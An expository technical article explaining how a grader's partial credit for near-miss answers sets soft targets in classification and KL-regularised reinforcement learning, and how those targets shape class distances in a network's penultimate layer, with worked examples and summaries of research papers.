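# How a Grader's Notion of Near-Misses Shapes a Model's Internal Representations

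## Graders, soft labels and internal representations

In machine learning, a grader is anything that scores a model's output during training. It may be the label on a photograph, a short program, a rubric (a list of weighted criteria) that a judge applies, or a reward model, which is a second model trained on people's preferences to give outputs a numerical score. Some graders only separate right from wrong, but many give partial credit, a score strictly between those of a fully wrong answer and a fully right one. A near-miss is a wrong answer that earns more credit than other wrong answers. A grader with partial credit therefore defines which answers are close to each other, whether or not its designer thought about it.

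A neural network also places some inputs closer together than others. It computes its output layer by layer, and at each layer it represents the input as a vector of numbers (activations). Two inputs are close when their vectors lie near each other. The question is whether two answers that the grader treats as alike end up with similar representations inside the model.

### What a grader counts as close

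OpenAI's *Graders*, a documentation page for developers who train or test models, advises them to "produce a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp". It gives a common reason for partial credit, which is that gradual differences in score give the training algorithm more information to learn from. OpenAI has scheduled the shutdown of graders in evaluation workflows for November 30, 2026, and existing customers can start new fine-tuning jobs only until January 6, 2027. The page's examples are still useful because they show in a few lines the decisions that partial credit requires.

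In one of them, a language model acts as the judge and is instructed to give 1 for an exact match, 0.5 if the answer is "somewhat similar in meaning" to the reference, and 0 otherwise. The sample code then tests the grader with a reference answer of 1.0 and a model answer of 0.9. The instructions don't specify whether 0.9 is similar in meaning to 1.0, so the judge model has to decide, and its own sense of closeness enters the training signal.

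In another example, a grader checks a record that contains a name and an email address. It scores the name by a fuzzy match, which returns a value between 0 and 1 depending on how closely the spelling agrees, and the address by an exact match, which returns 0 or 1. It then averages the two. If a misspelt name gets 0.9 and the address is right, the record scores 0.95. If the name is perfect but the address has one wrong letter, the record scores 0.5, the same as it would with a completely different address. The exact match is sensible, since mail to a misspelt address does not arrive, but choosing it is a decision about distance. The grader treats slightly misspelt names as close to the right name and all wrong addresses as equally far from the right address.

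Developers can change the distance between an error and the correct answer without changing the answer itself. OpenAI warns that requiring a function call's arguments to match exactly under-rewards a model that submits 1 where the reference has 1.0. It suggests using a text-similarity score or a judge model instead, which would score some errors as closer to the reference.

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* uses a finer scale, with five steps from 0.0 to 1.0, to grade answers about a fictional company's security policy. One question is whether the company encrypts data in transit, which the policy does not mention, so the right answer calls for a review. The statement that the company encrypts data both in transit and at rest gets 0.5. The vaguer "All data is protected with encryption" gets 0.25, and the statement that data in transit is unencrypted gets 0.0. The half-credit answer is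 right about data at rest, but on this scale an unfounded claim that data in transit is encrypted is still a nearer miss than an unfounded claim that it is not. In training, the system samples several answers to each prompt, grades them, and adjusts the model so that higher-scoring answers become more likely. A model that does not yet give the right answer will therefore tend to shift toward saying that the data is encrypted.

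Writing down the score for every pair of correct answer and given answer fills a matrix, the grader's target similarity. Take a classifier for photographs of beavers, otters, cars and trucks, and a grader that gives half credit for the wrong animal or the wrong vehicle:

| Correct answer | beaver | otter | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beaver | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| otter | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
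| car | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| truck | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

A pass/fail grader's matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else. The matrix need not be symmetric. For example, a grader might give half credit for "dog" when the label is "poodle", but none for "poodle" when the label is "dog" and the picture shows a terrier. For open-ended text, nobody could write out the whole matrix, but each grade is still one of its entries.

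### Labels, logits and loss

In image classification, the grader is usually a label. A one-hot label puts probability 1 on the correct class and 0 on all others. A soft label spreads probability over several classes, for example 0.8 on beaver and 0.2 on otter.

The network produces probabilities of its own. Its last layer computes a raw score for each class, the logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits z into probabilities p:

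pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. If the logits for beaver, otter, car and truck are 6, 4, 0 and 0, the probabilities at T = 1 are 0.877, 0.119, 0.002 and 0.002. At T = 4 they flatten to 0.487, 0.295, 0.109 and 0.109.

The small probabilities a classifier gives to wrong classes carry information about similarity. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the example of a picture of a BMW. A good classifier will hardly ever mistake it for a garbage truck, but that error is still many times more probable than mistaking it for a carrot. The probabilities also differ between images of the same class. One handwritten 2 might get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and another 2 the reverse. Hinton and his co-authors called this "a rich similarity structure over the data".

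Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy between its probabilities p and the target y, −Σₖ yₖ log pₖ. With a one-hot label, the loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, because every other term is zero. Consider the prediction above for a picture of a beaver, and a second prediction with the values for otter and truck exchanged, so that truck is the most likely class after beaver. Under the one-hot label, both have a loss of 0.13. Under the soft label with 0.2 on otter, the loss is 0.53 for the original prediction and 1.33 for the one that favours truck over otter.

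This pressure on probabilities also affects the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits, because the logit of class k is the product of the penultimate vector x with a weight vector wₖ. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) treats wₖ as a template for the class. The squared distance between x and wₖ is ‖x − wₖ‖² = xᵀx − 2xᵀwₖ + wₖᵀwₖ. The term xᵀx is the same for every class and wₖᵀwₖ usually varies little, so a high logit means that x lies close to the template. Training on beavers with some target probability on "otter" therefore roughly amounts to keeping their penultimate vectors within a certain distance of the otter template.

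Researchers often summarise the penultimate layer by its class means, the average representations of all inputs in each class. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, also compute a class distance matrix, whose entry for two classes is the average squared distance between the representations of an input from one and an input from the other. This matrix has the same shape as the grader's, so one can compare the two.

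### Comparing two networks

The units in one network rarely correspond to the units in another. The usual solution, familiar from neuroscience, is to measure the similarities among each network's own representations and then compare those similarities across networks. *Representational geometry*, a review of the method, describes its main convenience as not having to work out which unit corresponds to which.

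Suppose two networks with three penultimate units see one picture of each class. Network A computes (2, 1, 0) for the beaver, (2, −1, 0) for the otter, (−2, 0, 1) for the car and (−2, 0, −1) for the truck. Network B computes (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). The dot product of two vectors serves as their similarity, with A's value first and B's second:

| A / B | beaver | otter | car | truck |
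|---|---|---|---|---|
| beaver | 5 / 3 | 3 / −1 | −4 / −1 | −4 / −1 |
| otter | 3 / −1 | 5 / 3 | −4 / −1 | −4 / −1 |
| car | −4 / −1 | −4 / −1 | 5 / 3 | 3 / −1 |
| truck | −4 / −1 | −4 / −1 | 3 / −1 | 5 / 3 |

In A the beaver is 2 units from the otter and 4.2 from the car. In B every pair is 2.8 apart. Both networks could classify the four pictures perfectly.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks, condenses such a pair of matrices into one score from 0 to 1. First subtract each unit's average over all inputs (in the example the averages are already zero). Then, with K and L as the two matrices of dot products,

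CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

For A and B this gives 80/√(264 × 48), or 0.71. A third network that arranged its vectors as A does, but paired the beaver with the car and the otter with the truck, would score 68/264 against A, or 0.26. Both scores look high, given that B has no near-misses and the third network has the wrong ones. This is partly because the calculation includes the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and an input resembles itself in any network. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no unbiased estimator, and they trace part of the upward bias in the standard estimate of the quantities used to compute it to these self-comparisons. A CKA score therefore means little without another score for comparison.

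Rotating all of A's vectors together, renumbering its units or rescaling every activation by the same factor leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching one direction more than another changes it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because, as they prove, an index unchanged by every invertible linear map would give the same value for any two full-rank representations with at least as many units as inputs. As a check, they trained ten copies of one network from different random starts and tested whether each layer's best match in another copy was the corresponding layer. Linear CKA, the version given here, identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression.

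Models with different similarity matrices can still have the same abilities. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) analyse four artificial neurons that encode a direction on a circle. Rotating the neurons' preferred directions together raises the similarity of two inputs at right angles from 0 to 0.5, but a linear readout can recover the input perfectly at every rotation.

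### Three claims about what the grader changes

The weakest claim is that when the model errs, it errs toward answers to which the grader gives credit. Counting errors is enough to test this. It would be surprising if this never happened, because the loss or the reward acts directly on outputs. Changes to the final layer's weights alone could produce the effect without changing any internal representation.

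A stronger claim is that class means in the penultimate layer lie close together where the grader gives partial credit and far apart where it gives none, so that the class distance matrix follows the grader's matrix.

The most ambitious claim is that the grader changes features in earlier layers, and that these changes carry over to tasks it never scored. Researchers can test this by freezing those layers, training a new classifier on top of them for a different task, and checking whether the grader's notion of which answers are close helps or hurts performance.

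Evidence for the claim about distances is not enough to establish the claim about features. Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and CIFAR-100 with a hundred, and found that their early layers were similar but their later layers were not. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) reports a related pattern in small language models trained on artificial languages. Geometry that follows the labels was generally strongest near the output, while similarity that came from the inputs could remain visible in earlier layers. A grader might therefore rearrange the last layer thoroughly but change the earlier layers very little.

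### Why a correlation is not enough

Otters and beavers look alike in photographs because both are brown and furry and are often pictured near water. If a grader gives half credit for confusing them and the trained network places them close together, the two matrices will correlate, but the visual similarity may be the whole explanation. Müller and colleagues found that similar classes also sat close together in a network trained with one-hot labels on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with many breeds of dog. Toy poodles and miniature poodles formed neighbouring clusters in the penultimate layer, although the labels contained no information about which breeds were related.

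A network's representations can even preserve differences between images that the labels ignore. Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, so that airplanes and dogs, for instance, had the same label. By the end of training, the network's representations formed five tight clusters, one for each label, but the two original classes remained separate inside each cluster. An unsupervised clustering step followed by a linear classifier recovered the original ten classes with over 93% accuracy on test images, about what the same architecture achieves when trained on all ten labels.

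When researchers measure a model also matters. In one of the languages that Zhao and colleagues built, each input has a colour and a shape, and each combination has its own one-hot label, so the labels place a red circle no closer to a red square than to a blue star. Early in training, the models' similarity matrices nevertheless reflected how many attributes the inputs shared. Later this structure faded toward equal separation, most clearly in the larger models. If a grader rewarded shared colour, someone who measured such a model halfway through training could easily attribute structure from the inputs to the grader.

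Measures of representational similarity have the same weakness. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compared the first layers of two random networks on 20 images. Both networks were made by adding heavy noise to every weight of a pretrained one. Their CKA similarity was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the pretrained network and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which should have more in common. Regressing the similarity of the raw images out of both networks' similarity matrices lowered the scores to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the related pair.

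*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) also shows that raw CKA between unrelated representations rises with the number of units relative to the number of inputs, and that reporting the best match among many pairs of layers raises the score further. To correct for both effects, Gröger, Wen and Brbić repeatedly shuffle which input goes with which vector, recompute the score each time, and count only what exceeds this baseline. When they applied this correction to earlier reports that large vision and language models converge on one geometry, most of the global agreement disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are neighbours remained.

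Shuffling controls for chance agreement but not for the real resemblance between otters and beavers. To isolate the grader's effect, an experimenter has to keep the images and the architecture fixed and change only the credit, for instance by scrambling which classes count as close. If the model now gets half credit for calling an otter a truck, and its representations of otters move toward those of trucks, the images cannot be the reason for the shift.

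## How partial credit becomes a target distribution

A soft label gives a classifier a target probability for each answer. Reinforcement learning for language models usually sets such a target too, even though a reward only scores answers the model has produced. Training usually combines the reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and exactly one distribution over answers best balances the two. That distribution is a soft label, and it depends on both the grader and the starting model.

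### From rewards to probabilities

In reinforcement learning, the model in training is the policy, a probability distribution over outputs. Let q be a policy, r(y) the reward for output y, and a the reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q has moved from a:

KL(q‖a) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/a(y))

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Training looks for the policy with the highest value of

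J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β KL(q‖a)

where β sets the price of moving away from the reference. To find it, define a "tilted" version of the reference policy,

p\*(y) = a(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(p\*(y)/a(y)) + β log Z. Substitute this into J and the terms in a cancel, which leaves

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q‖p\*)

The first term does not depend on q, and the second is zero only if q equals p\*. The best policy is therefore p\*, the reference policy times exp(reward/β). *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the same result from a more general identity. It also notes that control theorists had the formula by 2007, long before researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

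If the reference policy is uniform, it drops out of the formula, leaving a softmax with the rewards as logits and β as the temperature.

Suppose a photograph shows an otter, and the grader gives 1 for "otter", 0.5 for "beaver" and 0 for "truck". With a uniform reference and β = 0.25, the three exponentials are 54.6, 7.39 and 1, and the target probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. A policy that always answers "otter" gets the full reward of 1 but has a penalty of 0.275, for a total of 0.725. The tilted policy answers "beaver" 12% of the time, yet its total is higher, at 0.761, because its reward is 0.925 and its penalty is 0.164.

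A soft label can also be translated into a reward. If the soft label t gives every answer some probability, the reward β log(t(y)/a(y)) has t as its optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a reward of this kind to make reinforcement learning reproduce a chosen mixture of two bell curves. To get the soft label 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 in the otter example, the grader would have to award 1, 0.58 and 0.31, or those scores all shifted by the same constant. Giving an answer exactly zero probability would take a reward of minus infinity, so any finite score for "truck" leaves it some probability in the target if the reference policy gives it some.

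### What the model already believed

Reference policies are rarely uniform. If the starting model gives otter, beaver and truck probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the same rewards produce a target of 0.702, 0.285 and 0.013. The odds between two answers explain the change:

p\*(i)/p\*(j) = a(i)/a(j) × exp((r(i) − r(j))/β)

At β = 0.25, a half-point lead multiplies the odds by 7.4. The odds of otter against beaver rise from 1:3 to about 2.5:1, and the odds of beaver against truck rise from 3:1 to 22:1.

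The last three columns show the target for several combinations of grader and reference policy, always with β = 0.25 and in the order otter, beaver, truck:

| Rewards | Reference policy | otter | beaver | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | uniform | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1, 0, 0 | uniform | 0.965 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.702 | 0.285 | 0.013 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.932 | 0.051 | 0.017 |
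| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.884 | 0.060 | 0.057 |

In the fourth row the grader is pass/fail, but the target still makes beaver three times as probable as truck, because the starting model did. In the last row the grader gives half credit for beaver, but the starting model favored truck so strongly that the two wrong answers end up almost equally probable. Nobody can infer the grader's notion of closeness from a trained model's probabilities without also knowing the starting model's probabilities.

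For the same reason, the size of β means little by itself. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calculates the β at which 90% of a model's answers pass a pass/fail check. It is 0.23 if 10% passed at the start and 0.45 if half did.

Some methods weaken the influence of the starting model. *FERPO* (2026) combines a KL penalty, with weight λ, and an entropy bonus, with weight τ, which rewards spreading probability over many actions. The resulting target raises the earlier policy to the power λ/(τ + λ), which flattens that policy because the power is less than 1. If τ and λ are both 0.125, the third row of the table becomes 0.798, 0.187 and 0.015, about halfway back to the target for a uniform reference.

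Other methods strengthen it. In self-distillation with sampled demonstrations, a copy of the model is shown a correct answer to the question, then used to teach the model that has not seen it. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, prove that the optimum is again a tilted reference policy, but that the reward in the exponent is replaced by a measure of how much more probable an answer becomes once the model has seen the demonstration. Answers that resemble the demonstration by the model's own measure gain most. In a small simulation with two equally rewarded regions of actions, ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty kept both regions, while self-distillation collapsed onto the one the starting policy slightly favoured.

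### Training on sampled near-misses

With three answers, we can compute the target and train on it as a soft label, but for text, Z is a sum over every possible output, so training has to approach the target through samples. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, do this in a way that resembles ordinary supervised learning. For each correct output y\*, they define a distribution proportional to exp(r(y, y\*)/τ), where τ is a temperature. They draw an output from this distribution, usually a slightly corrupted copy of y\*, and train the model to produce it as if it were the correct one.

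The method, known as RAML, has no reference policy, so its target depends only on the grader. It has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a uniform reference and β = τ. To fit the model p to the target t, RAML minimises KL(t‖p), which equals the cross-entropy with t as the soft label, up to a constant, whereas reinforcement learning minimises KL(p‖t).

KL(t‖p) averages over outputs drawn from the target. It becomes large wherever the target has probability and the model has almost none, so the model has to cover every near-miss in the target, even if it wastes some probability elsewhere. KL(p‖t) averages over the model's own outputs. It penalizes the model for producing outputs that are improbable under the target, but only slightly for leaving out part of the target. If the model can match the target exactly, minimizing either divergence gives the same distribution.

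A toy model in Dymetman's study of binary rewards shows what happens when a model cannot match its target distribution. Each output is a string of three symbols from a three-symbol alphabet, and it passes if the first and last symbols agree. The policy chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so its choice of the third can't depend directly on the first. Trained in the reinforcement learning direction with β = 0.1, it put 97% of its probability on one of the nine passing strings. Trained in the other direction, the one RAML uses, toward the starting model's distribution over passing strings, the same kind of policy stayed far closer to that distribution, but only 39% of its strings passed. This difference between the directions does not depend on the reward being pass/fail. A limited model trained by reinforcement learning may drop near-misses that the target contains, and one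 trained with RAML may produce failures that the target hardly contains.

RAML also samples from a fixed distribution in which nearly every sample is informative, whereas reinforcement learning samples from the model, which changes as it trains and may rarely produce anything that earns a reward. Norouzi and colleagues could therefore train from random initial weights. Earlier attempts to optimise such rewards directly had started from a model already trained on correct outputs. *FERPO* also fits its reward-tilted target in the same direction as RAML.

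Norouzi and colleagues tested RAML on speech recognition with the TIMIT recordings, where the output is a sequence of phones (speech sounds) and each insertion, deletion or substitution relative to the correct sequence lowers the reward by one. At τ = 0.6, more than 60% of sampled targets of length 20 were still intact. At τ = 0.9, nearly all contained errors, often five to nine of them. The phone error rate on test data was nevertheless lowest at τ = 0.9, averaging 19.9% over four runs, compared with 22.2% for ordinary training and 20.4% at τ = 1. The gain was smaller in English-to-French translation, where the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 36.5 to 36.9.

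It is hard to tell from these gains whether a good notion of closeness matters. The reward counted edits, and the procedure drew replacement phones uniformly from a list of 61, so confusing "b" with "p" was penalized as much as confusing "b" with "s". Part of the benefit may come from training on softened targets of any kind. A version with the same amount of noise but a different notion of distance would have separated the two explanations, but Norouzi and colleagues did not run one.

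### The target need not favour the best answer

A target built from rewards does not always put its highest probability on the answer with the highest expected reward. Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017) raised this problem in *Softmax Q-Distribution Estimation for Structured Prediction* for inputs with more than one correct output. Under the Bayes decision rule, the best answer is the one with the highest reward averaged over the possible correct outputs. Averaging the rewards first and then exponentiating gives a target that puts its highest probability on this answer. RAML instead exponentiates and normalises the rewards for each correct output separately, then averages the resulting distributions.

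For example, half of the annotators might label a blurred photograph "otter" and the other half "beaver". The grader gives 1 for the correct label, 0 for the other animal, and 0.6 for the cautious answer "aquatic mammal" whichever label is correct. The cautious answer is the best choice because its expected reward is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for each specific answer. But at τ = 0.25, RAML's target, averaged over the two labels, gives 0.417 to each specific answer and only 0.165 to the cautious one. Averaging the rewards over the labels before computing the target would instead give 0.286 to each specific answer and 0.427 to the cautious one.

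Raising the temperature brings the two targets closer together. Ma and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between them is at most 2R/τ, where R is the largest possible reward. In the example, RAML's target does favour the cautious answer at τ = 2, but the probabilities are 0.331, 0.331 and 0.338, so a model would need very precise estimates to benefit.

The problem was hard to detect on real data. Ma and colleagues compared the two targets on image captioning, where every picture has at least five human captions, and found no significant difference in average reward. The best scores were 10.91 for the corrected target, 10.88 for RAML, and 10.71 for ordinary training. The two targets are identical if each input occurs only once in the training data.

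Their other experiments suggest a more tangible drawback. In German-to-English translation, RAML raised the BLEU score from 27.7 to 28.8 but lowered the share of sentences that exactly matched the reference from 3.8% to 3.4%. In parsing, it attached more individual words correctly (91.1% against 90.7%) but got fewer whole sentences right (39.4% against 39.9%). Both measures improved in a third task, recognising names. A model that learns from near-misses as well as the correct answer can thus produce the exact answer slightly less often, although the differences were small and did not appear in every task.

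### How near-miss credit vanishes from the target

As β shrinks, the exponential magnifies every difference in reward. Without a KL penalty, the optimum contains only the top-scoring answers. If a single answer has the highest score, the target is one-hot, and a grader that gives 0.5 for "beaver" produces the same final target as one that gives 0. If several answers tie for first place, any distribution over them is optimal. Dymetman shows that with a very small penalty, the target keeps the reference policy's proportions among the tied answers.

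A formula in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) indicates how soon this happens. For the best option to reach a probability of 1 − ε in the target, it is enough that its lead in reward over every other option, divided by β, is at least

ln[(1 − a)(1 − ε) / (aε)]

where a is its probability under the reference policy. If it starts at 0.2 and the threshold is 99%, the result is about 6. With β = 0.25 the lead would have to be 1.5 points, more than a scale from 0 to 1 allows. With β = 0.01 a lead of 0.06 is enough, and half credit for a near-miss multiplies its odds against the correct answer by e⁻⁵⁰, which is practically zero.

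Actual training runs do use such small values, or no penalty at all. But Nicolicioiu and colleagues point out that training starts from the reference policy and rarely continues to convergence, so the model usually stays fairly close to it even without an explicit penalty. Its probabilities then depend on the course of training as well as on the distribution it would eventually converge to.

Partial credit affects how a model's answer probabilities change during training, even when it doesn't affect where they end up. Training to maximize expected reward changes each answer's logit at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the current average. If a model gives otter 0.01, beaver 0.30 and truck 0.69, the average reward is 0.16, and the logit for beaver initially rises twelve times as fast as the one for otter. Under a pass/fail grader, the beaver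 logit would fall slightly. Whether beaver's early rise helps the model reach the right answer or leaves it stuck on the near-miss depends on training dynamics, which a later section covers.

A different objective could keep near-misses in the final target without a reference policy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward itself, which a KL penalty only opposes. It proposes dividing each reward by the policy's current probability for that outcome, which leads to probabilities proportional to the rewards. In the otter example, otter would get a probability of two thirds, beaver one third and truck zero.

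### What a single score leaves out

Every target so far depends on how far each answer is from the correct one. If "beaver" and "seal" both get 0.5 on a photograph of an otter, those scores do not show whether a beaver resembles a seal. In classification, photographs of beavers can supply this information, because the grader scores "seal" on those too, and each class has its own row in the target similarity matrix. An open-ended question to a language model usually comes with only one such row. Two wrong answers with the same score receive the same tilt, so the ratio of their target probabilities is the same as in the starting model.

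Rubrics seem to offer more, since a judge checks each answer against several criteria. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) generated rubrics with five to ten weighted criteria from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. A judge model that could see the source passage scored each answer on every criterion, while the model in training saw only the question. The reward was the weighted average of the scores.

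Suppose a rubric has three criteria: the answer states the right conclusion, uses the right terminology and mentions an important caveat. The table gives four possible answers, first with equal weights and then with weights of 4, 2 and 1:

| Answer | Conclusion | Terminology | Caveat | Equal weights | Weights 4, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
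| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

With equal weights, the eight possible patterns of verdicts produce only four reward levels, so A and B tie although only one has the right conclusion. The unequal weights give each pattern a different reward, which is enough to rank them, but a single sum still cannot show which criteria two answers have in common. The rewards for A and C are only 0.14 apart although the answers differ on every criterion, while the rewards for A and D are 0.29 apart although the answers agree on two of the three.

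Bhattarai and colleagues say their method exposes the structure of evaluation to the optimiser, but they also state that the optimiser receives only the scalar reward. They train with GRPO. The model writes 32 answers to each question, and an answer's reward relative to the others in its group sets the strength of the update for every token in it. A sentence that earned credit for terminology therefore gets the same update strength as a sentence in the same answer that got the conclusion wrong.

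The 8-billion-parameter model they trained still improved its score on held-out rubrics from 26.1% to 71.7%, compared with 41.8% for supervised training on answers from the same documents. Its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions not drawn from those documents, rose from 24.2% to 32.3%. But this was a single run in which the same judge model provided the rewards and the held-out scores, and Bhattarai and colleagues did not train a comparison model on pass/fail rewards or a single overall grade. The result is evidence that a summed rubric can work as a reward, but it doesn't show how much the separate criteria contributed. Their KL coefficient was 0.01. If a rubric had ten equally weighted criteria, passing one more would multiply an answer's odds in the final target by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so near-misses would be almost absent from it.

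Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, try to recover some of the information that the sum discards. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates a student's ability from which questions they answered correctly. In their adaptation, called Rubric Response Theory, each criterion has a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of passing rises with the answer's quality. A small network predicts both from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The reward is the quality level that best explains the pattern of verdicts, given a bell-shaped prior over quality.

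Passing a hard criterion therefore counts for more than passing an easy one, so answers with equal totals can receive different rewards. The order of unequal totals can change too, as Yazdani and colleagues prove for the patterns of answers A and C. C gets 0.28 and A gets −0.28 if the three criteria are equally difficult, but A overtakes C if the conclusion is hard enough to get right. In the setting of their proof, the conclusion must be extremely difficult for this to happen. At a difficulty of 3, C still leads by 0.75 to 0.51. At 4, where an answer of average quality would pass about 3 times in 100,000, A leads by 0.78 to 0.76. The method more commonly breaks ties than reorders unequal totals. Across their datasets and models, it left between 2% and 58% fewer tied pairs of answers than summed points did.

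The gain varied by model. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with the new rewards satisfied 1.7 percentage points more criteria than one trained with summed points, averaged over four datasets. For two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each condition had only one training run.

The new reward is still a single number. The theory assumes that all criteria in a rubric reflect one underlying quality and that the verdicts are independent of each other given that quality. Yazdani and colleagues found that the fitted quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria, so the assumption holds fairly well on their rubrics. But even when it holds, answers of the same quality can pass different criteria, so two answers with quite different strengths can still get almost the same reward.

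## How target probabilities set distances between classes

A soft label directly sets only the target probabilities, but under fairly simple assumptions it also determines how far apart the class means end up in the penultimate layer. The theory behind this began with one-hot labels.

### Equal spacing under one-hot labels

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers using three network architectures and seven datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. Every dataset had one-hot labels and the same number of images per class. The researchers kept training long after the networks classified nearly all their training images correctly. In this late phase, the penultimate layer became highly regular, a pattern they named neural collapse.

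The representations of each class contracted toward their class mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, approached equal lengths and the widest equal angles that C directions allow, which have a cosine of −1/(C − 1). The means of three classes form an equilateral triangle, and those of four form a regular tetrahedron. The classifier's weight vectors lined up with the class means, so picking the highest logit was equivalent to picking the nearest class mean.

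If collapse were complete, all classes would be equally far apart. The toy and miniature poodles that Müller and colleagues found side by side in a network trained on one-hot labels would be as far from each other as from a truck. We would expect this equal spacing if distances followed the target, because all the wrong answers have equal entries in a pass/fail grader's matrix. Equal spacing is therefore the baseline for judging what partial credit adds.

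### Treating representations as free variables

Most proofs of neural collapse use the unconstrained features model, which leaves out the images and every layer before the penultimate one. It treats the penultimate-layer vector of each training input as a free variable, so training adjusts only these vectors and the weights of the final layer. The usual justification is that a large network can map its inputs almost anywhere.

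Take K classes with one vector hₖ for each, and let qₖ be the target distribution for class k. W contains the classifier's weights and H has the vectors hₖ as its columns. The model minimises

(1/K) Σₖ CE(qₖ, softmax(Whₖ)) + (λ/2)(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²)

CE is the cross-entropy, ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W, and λ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large values that here also applies to the representations.

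Since the cross-entropy equals KL(q‖p) up to a constant, the predicted probabilities p approach the targets as λ shrinks toward zero. Softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits, so we can subtract their average. This leaves exactly one solution for each class:

zᵢ = ln qᵢ − (1/K) Σⱼ ln qⱼ

The targets thus determine the centred logits, provided that every target probability is positive. They do not determine the representations, because many pairs W and H have the same product. In *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification*, Beggas (2026) notes that the loss determines the logits, but that the angles and distances between representations depend on a further condition. Weight decay supplies one such condition by keeping the total size of W and H as small as possible.

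With single numbers it is easy to see how the penalty divides the work. If w × h must equal s, then w² + h² is smallest when both are √s. For matrices, the singular value decomposition writes the centred logit matrix as L = UΣVᵀ. Each column of V describes one distinction between the classes, the matching column of U gives its effect on the logits, and Σ holds the strengths of the distinctions. The cheapest factorisation gives the square root of each strength to the classifier and the other square root to the representations. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, state the result as

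WWᵀ = UΣUᵀ and HᵀH = VΣVᵀ

HᵀH contains the dot products between the classes' representations, so it determines every distance between them. It leaves only the rotation of the whole arrangement undetermined.

### Four classes in two pairs

Suppose the target for each class is 0.85 for the correct answer, 0.11 for its partner (otter for beaver, truck for car) and 0.02 for each of the other two. A grader that gives half credit for the partner produces nearly the same target (0.853, 0.115, 0.016 and 0.016) when β = 0.25 and the reference policy is uniform.

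For a photograph of a beaver, the centred log targets are 2.39, 0.34, −1.36 and −1.36. The matrix for all four classes contains three distinctions. Animals against vehicles has a strength of 5.45, and beaver against otter and car against truck have 2.04 each. Giving the representations the square root of each strength places them as follows, up to rotation:

| Class | Animal or vehicle | Which animal | Which vehicle |
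|---|---|---|---|
| beaver | 1.17 | 1.01 | 0 |
| otter | 1.17 | −1.01 | 0 |
| car | −1.17 | 0 | 1.01 |
| truck | −1.17 | 0 | −1.01 |

In this example L is symmetric and none of its eigenvalues are negative, so HᵀH equals L itself. The squared distance between two classes is then twice the difference between their correct-class logit and the logit for the other class:

‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² = 2 ln(q_correct/q_other)

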